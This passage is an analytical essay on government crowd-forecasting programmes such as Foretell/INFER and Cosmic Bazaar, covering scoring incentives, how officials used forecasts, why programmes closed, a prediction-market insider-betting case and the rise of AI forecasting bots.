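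In April 2021 the programme also started paying 50 "pro forecasters" a monthly fee. Pineda (2021) wrote in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* that Cultivate chose most of them for scoring well on at least ten questions in the first season, and a few for their strong records on other platforms. They took a training course and forecast for at least 10 hours a month. A badge identified them on the site so that others could study or challenge their reasoning. Pineda expected some to leave, and invited regular forecasters who usually beat the median to compete for their places.

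Foretell also tried to make forecasting sociable. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and one of Foretell's "ambassadors", recalls meeting a group every two weeks to work on forecasts together. The programme held monthly live events as well.

For organizations running their own programmes, ARLIS recommends telling people who will receive their forecasts and how those will affect decisions, and having senior leaders respond regularly. It also suggests switching off the leaderboard where competition might make people look bad. This is good advice for an intelligence agency, because many analysts feared a record of their errors. Getting leaders to respond is harder if they aren't reading the forecasts. CSET and Cultivate don't seem to have tested which of these measures kept people coming back.

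RAND's archive of the whole programme, including the years after 2023, records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 rationales. The organizers published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Forecasters made about 59 forecasts each on average, but the average doesn't show how many people stayed. A hundred regulars making five forecasts a week for five years would account for 130,000 forecasts, and thousands of others could have left after their first week. There were about nine rationales for every ten forecasts, which is impressive, although a single word counts the same as a page of evidence.

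### What the scores rewarded

Leaderboards also give people a reason to chase points. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined how this can conflict with giving useful forecasts. Sempere was also a forecaster and co-wrote the report advising companies against internal markets.

If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, someone who averages 0.16 should avoid any question whose true probability lies between 20 and 80%. Even if they know that probability exactly, their expected score on the question would be worse than 0.16. These are often the questions policymakers most need help with.

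Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate, wrote in reply to a forum post about these incentives that relative scores largely solve the problem. A hard question is hard for everyone, so a forecaster gains by answering it whenever they can improve on the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen agree that the problem disappears if a site adds up relative scores, as Foretell did.

Sempere and Lawsen differ from Roesch on copying the crowd forecast. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who copies it never scores worse than the average member, for the same reason that the crowd never does. Roesch says that copying earns the same as not forecasting. Both are right, but they use different benchmarks, since copying can beat the average member's score but can only tie the crowd forecast's score.

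A worse problem arises when a question can end early. Cultivate's software scored people over the time that a question was open. Imagine a bill that has a 10% chance of passing in the next two weeks and otherwise won't pass this year. If it passes, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they are only two weeks out of 52. For someone who forecasts p for two weeks and 0 afterwards, the expected score is

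0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The honest forecast of 10% gives an expected score of 0.081, but to get the best possible score, 0.026, the forecaster must claim that the chance is 74%. Counting the first two weeks as 2/52 of the score in both cases would again give the honest forecast the best expected score.

This matters because many policy questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on Good Judgment Open, another site that used Cultivate's software, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The early forecasts look too high, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated them on purpose, and one example is weak evidence. A related temptation appeared on Foretell, under a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook on antitrust grounds by January 2025. One of the site's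 top forecasters wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would probably come too late for them to care.

Roesch accepted some of the other criticisms, including that forecasters have a reason to keep useful information out of their rationales, though they can't hide their probabilities from each other. Weaker rationales still make forecasts less useful to policymakers, since ARLIS reports that many recipients find the reasoning among the most useful parts of a forecast. Roesch also worried that prizes for the top few places encourage people to distort their forecasts.

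But Roesch's main point was that getting people to forecast at all had been "a much, much bigger problem" than flaws in the scoring. Foretell's turnout makes that easy to believe. Still, correcting a formula takes much less work than recruiting hundreds of forecasters, and Roesch's comments don't cover questions that end early.

### What forecasting can offer AI policy

Siegel does not seem to have said publicly what crowd forecasting can and cannot offer AI policy. Siegel's closest concession is a general one from 2009, that pilots fail when nobody can settle the questions or use the answers. The projects Cultivate supported and other researchers' objections give a better idea of the limits.

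Crowds can help most with near-term figures that somebody already publishes, such as defence spending on AI, private investment or chip production. They can also forecast whether a regulator will act by a given date. For an official considering export controls on chips, a crowd can estimate how much revenue US manufacturers would lose over the next two years. Definitions cause trouble even with published figures. Chris Adams, one of the programme's top forecasters, says in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that having a named dataset helped, but that it was still possible to misread how a metric was defined.

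The official must then decide how much lost revenue to accept to slow a rival's progress, which is a question about values. Foretell's organizers accepted that forecasting can't answer such questions. Their *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* distinguishes debates about what should happen from debates about what will happen, and offers forecasting as a way to advance the latter.

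Distant and unprecedented events are harder still. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Tetlock thereby concedes a problem for his own proposal with Scoblic, which depends on finding such proxies. Chip output, for example, may indicate how fast AI is developing, but it is little help in predicting whether an advanced system would be safe.

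When nobody can score a forecast for decades, readers have to judge it by its reasoning. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* questions how well justified many of these forecasts are. It praises a study of why experts disagree about AI risk, but finds mostly long chains of argument in it.

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the researcher Saffron Huang calls trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" and stresses that people can shape what happens. This is a serious worry if a confident forecast persuades people that an outcome is inevitable, but less of one for INFER's early warnings, which were meant to let governments act in time. However, if forecasters warn of a chip shortage and officials prevent it, those forecasters lose points. Organizers can instead ask what will happen if the government does nothing,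 but they can score the answers only if it does nothing.

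## Getting forecasts to decision-makers, and the programmes that closed, 2023–2026

A warning about chip supplies helps only if it reaches an official who can act on it. Suppose a crowd puts the chance of a shortage at 40%. An analyst has to notice the forecast and put it in a briefing, a senior official has to pass it on, and a minister has to face a choice that depends on it. If a stockpile would cost $20 million and save the country $100 million in a shortage, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a shortage is above 20%. A minister who had assumed 10% should therefore buy after seeing the crowd's forecast, but one who had assumed 30% would have bought without it.

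Siegel's advice is mostly about the people who present forecasts to officials. "You have to build up a trust relationship with these decision-makers," he said in The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), adding that the numbers need a story alongside them. Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, similarly said in the article that someone who thought war was 30% likely and hears that it is 70% likely needs to understand why the number is higher. Somebody therefore has to turn dozens of rationales into an explanation, which nobody did systematically for the ICPM. Siegel seems to have said little in print about what an official should do differently after receiving a forecast.

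A minister's staff may reject a percentage even from a trusted forecaster. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by the executive director of the Swift Centre, describes ministers who could not read a graph properly. The director, a former UK Treasury adviser, expects a minister's private office to send back a raw percentage as too technical. The essay recommends using numbers earlier, among the officials who draft the advice. If one official gives a policy a 30% chance of working and another gives it 70%, they have found a disagreement worth discussing before the advice reaches the minister. The Swift Centre also runs workshops of this kind. The final memo might contain no percentage. This approach is plausible, but it would make the influence of forecasting very hard to see from outside.

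Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, doubts that forecasts made outside government will change much, since officials can pick the ones that suit them. A better use might be to compare policy options, for example by estimating how likely Russia is to withdraw if the US sends Ukraine weapons and how likely if it doesn't. Such conditional forecasts bear directly on a decision, but they also draw forecasters into political arguments. Spokojny concedes that nobody has rigorously studied how well they work.

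### What officials did with the forecasts

INFER moved to RAND in February 2024 and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which Cultivate still helped to run. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had provided INFER's seed funding, and the founders had hoped to expand to classified government sites. After the move, many of the questions came from RAND's own researchers.

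One of them, Ying Yi Dang, wanted to know how China would respond to US export controls on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The programme's *China's Lithography Leap* gives the two questions Dang helped write. Before 2026, would a Chinese organization make a deep-ultraviolet machine that could process 140 wafers an hour? And before 2030, would one make or sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine, the more advanced kind, that could process 90? Dang planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts and use the results in proposals for US policy.

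These are sensible questions, but they are only about what China will achieve. An official deciding whether to tighten the controls needs to know how much difference tightening would make, which takes one forecast with tighter controls and one without.

RAND later compared the crowd with an expert panel in *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts typically make forecasts, then revise them after seeing each other's reasons. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the two groups identified similar factors and the panel was slightly more accurate. Only the first deadline had passed by then, so the accuracy comparison presumably rests on a single question.

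In *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, the programme reported collecting predictions on Syria, the South China Sea and other trouble spots at the request of an unnamed US government "stakeholder". The aim was to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. The programme also hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with RAND's analysts, a practical way to build the trust Siegel talked about. But the overview doesn't identify any decision that changed as a result.

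Britain has the best public example of a crowd forecast leading officials to act. Cosmic Bazaar, which ran on Cultivate's software, opened in April 2020 under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads on the methods and standards of British intelligence analysis. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. They could use only public information, and because the site was unclassified, they could log in from home.

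Officials worried that, with so much attention on covid-19, they would miss slower or more distant problems. In October 2020 the organizers asked about Mozambique, and the answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than people had thought. Others then looked more closely, and the crowd turned out to be right. The forecast changed what some officials paid attention to, though it isn't clear that it changed any policy. The Economist also reported that the site's findings were "trickling into" teams working on covid-19 and counter-terrorism, which suggests that officials were seeing the forecasts but doesn't show what they did with them.

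Ukrainian officials pose the questions they want answered on Sweden's Glimt, and members of the public make the forecasts. In May 2026 Siegel told Ingber that the Ukrainian government uses the results in some of its open-source analysis. Few crowd forecasts are known to be used in government analysis, but Siegel's statement is the only public evidence that these are, and it doesn't show that they influence decisions.

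Siegel also said that the Russians are trying to sully the site. Anyone can join a public crowd, so saboteurs could distort forecasts that a government at war is reading. If 100 honest forecasters average 30% and 25 saboteurs enter 95%, the average rises to 43%. The median would usually move much less, and giving more weight to people with good records would also help limit the distortion.

The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung runs workshops with government bodies, where participants choose signals that later become questions on its forecasting site. Siegel attended one where intelligence officers considered the future of NATO on Europe's eastern flank. The foundation has also sought forecasters through a podcast, *Wisdom of the Crowd*, on which Siegel was a guest with Warren Hatch, chief executive of the forecasting firm Good Judgment.

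Officials who choose a signal can also decide in advance how much it should change their minds. Rieber suggested asking how likely the signal would be if the feared future were arriving, and how likely if it weren't. If a Russian troop build-up were 30% likely when Moscow was preparing to test NATO and 5% likely otherwise, seeing one should multiply the odds of a test by six. An official who started at 10% should then move to 40%. People who have done this exercise have a reason to look at the crowd's answers. There is no public account of how Bertelsmann's participants used the answers to their questions.

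*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* credits other charitable spending with cage-free hens and lives saved from malaria, but sees little sign that forecasting has led to demonstrably better decisions. The Mozambique example is at best a partial answer to this criticism. The programmes don't seem to have kept the records needed to settle the question. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposed reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out. In a simple version of that review, officials would write down their plans before seeing the forecast.

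### How the programmes ended

The ICPM was the first to close, after its funding ran out in 2020 and no agency took it on. According to The Economist, US intelligence agencies had no active forecasting tournaments by April 2021, though some remained in the Pentagon and elsewhere.

Cosmic Bazaar had ended by May 2026, when Ingber reported that its forecasting work might resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The British government does not seem to have published a closing date or a reason.

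In May 2025, RAND (2025) wanted its Forecasting Initiative to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The programme ran until at least April 2026. Its organizers accepted forecasts on the profits of ASML, the Dutch lithography company, until 1 April and settled the question on 16 April. By August 2026 the site was a read-only archive, with a notice that the programme had concluded but no explanation.

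The ASML question had attracted 27 forecasters, and one on Arctic sea ice attracted 34, who correctly put the chance of a record low for March at 1%. Those are small crowds for a programme that had recorded more than 3,400 forecasters over its life, but two questions are too few to show that interest had collapsed.

None of the sponsors has said publicly that the forecasts were inaccurate or useless. In May 2026, RAND published the lithography study and the paper by Stebbins and colleagues on how forecasting could support intelligence analysts, so some of its researchers evidently still thought well of the method. But sponsors rarely close a programme that senior officials rely on, so I suspect the forecasts from the three closed programmes had few powerful readers, however good they were.

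### Real money and classified information

These government programmes paid nothing for a correct forecast. On the commercial markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people stake real money, and in 2026 this caused a scandal. US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces soldier, with using classified information to bet on the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke had helped plan the raid. According to Lazarus in *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*, he allegedly staked about $33,000 on Maduro losing office by the end of the month. The shares cost about 7 cents each and would pay a dollar if he was right, and he allegedly made a profit of more than $409,000.

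The potential harm to the government is much larger than the bettor's gain. Anyone can study Polymarket's trades, so a burst of buying at 7 cents might have warned Maduro. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told troops not to bet using nonpublic information and warned that such trades "create a signal" for enemies (ABC News, *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet*, 2026). He also worried that having money on an outcome could bias an analyst's judgement.

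The ICPM depended on people trading on secret knowledge. That was safe because the prices stayed on a classified network and the winnings had no cash value. Hegseth's ban covers financial bets, so it does not seem to rule out another market like the ICPM.

The scandal could still put governments off. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market on events in the Middle East, and Congress killed it within days, condemning it as a "federal betting parlor" on terrorism and assassination. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* attributes the cancellation to the optics of "betting on death" rather than any analytical failing. A politician who has just read about Van Dyke may not care that forecasters in an unpaid programme compete only for a place on a leaderboard, so an agency starting one now would be wise not to call it a market. No government seems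 to have cited the 2026 cases as a reason to close or refuse an unpaid programme, and the ICPM closed years before them.

Agencies might also read the prices on commercial markets for free. The Lowy Institute cites analysis showing that markets on subjects other than sport are more accurate with real money than with play money, though it rules out real money for agencies' own analysts. But a price on a public market may reflect an insider's leak or an enemy's manipulation, and an agency can't ask anonymous traders for their reasons.

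### What cheap AI forecasts change

By mid-2026, AI systems could forecast about as well as skilled people. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus describes a test of 173 AI forecasting bots on 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus compared them with the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, to avoid choosing bots that had merely been lucky on those 99. The professionals won by a small margin. The bots had 90 minutes to answer each question, and a new one arrived every two hours, day and night.

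Dan Schwarz says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI has already passed the superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. Schwarz runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, so he has a commercial interest in this claim. But Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, told a conference in June that AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). AI can also write forecasting questions, and in January 2026 one system produced 1,499 automatically.

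This removes much of the work that made earlier programmes hard to sustain. Nobody has to recruit hundreds of volunteers or take 20 employees away from their jobs for a single question. An official can have an answer the same afternoon and update it daily.

AI is a weaker substitute for a crowd inside a company. On the Vista project in Siegel's 2009 article, people knew about the delay and were hiding it from their bosses. An AI system that read only the official progress reports might conclude that the project was on schedule, whereas an anonymous crowd could use what nobody had dared to write down. AI can replace Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters more easily, because they used only public information.

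Cheap AI forecasts also change office politics. A manager can ask an AI system about a deadline without anyone else seeing the answer. That spares the manager embarrassment, but the vice-president no longer gets the early warning that Siegel was selling.

Choosing useful questions is harder to hand over to AI. According to the Swift Centre's director, people who build AI forecasting tools keep finding that their users don't know which issues to focus on, and want help with that more than they want a probability. One practitioner in the 2026 debate estimated that finding and specifying the right question provides at least half the benefit. Ezra Karger, who studies AI forecasting, told the June conference that researchers should start from questions policymakers care about. An AI system could suggest hundreds of questions about chip supplies. It might also pick out the few that matter to an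 official, but the official would have to share their plans with it and want the answers.

AI makes forecasts cheaper, but someone still has to take responsibility for using them, by putting them in the briefing and defending them when a specialist disagrees. AI can write the story that Siegel wanted alongside the numbers, but his 2021 remark about trust concerned a relationship between people. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland-security official, told the same conference that predictions should take officials "up to the point of decision" and that a human should be responsible from there. That person can still be blamed when a sound forecast misses, whether it came from a crowd or an AI.
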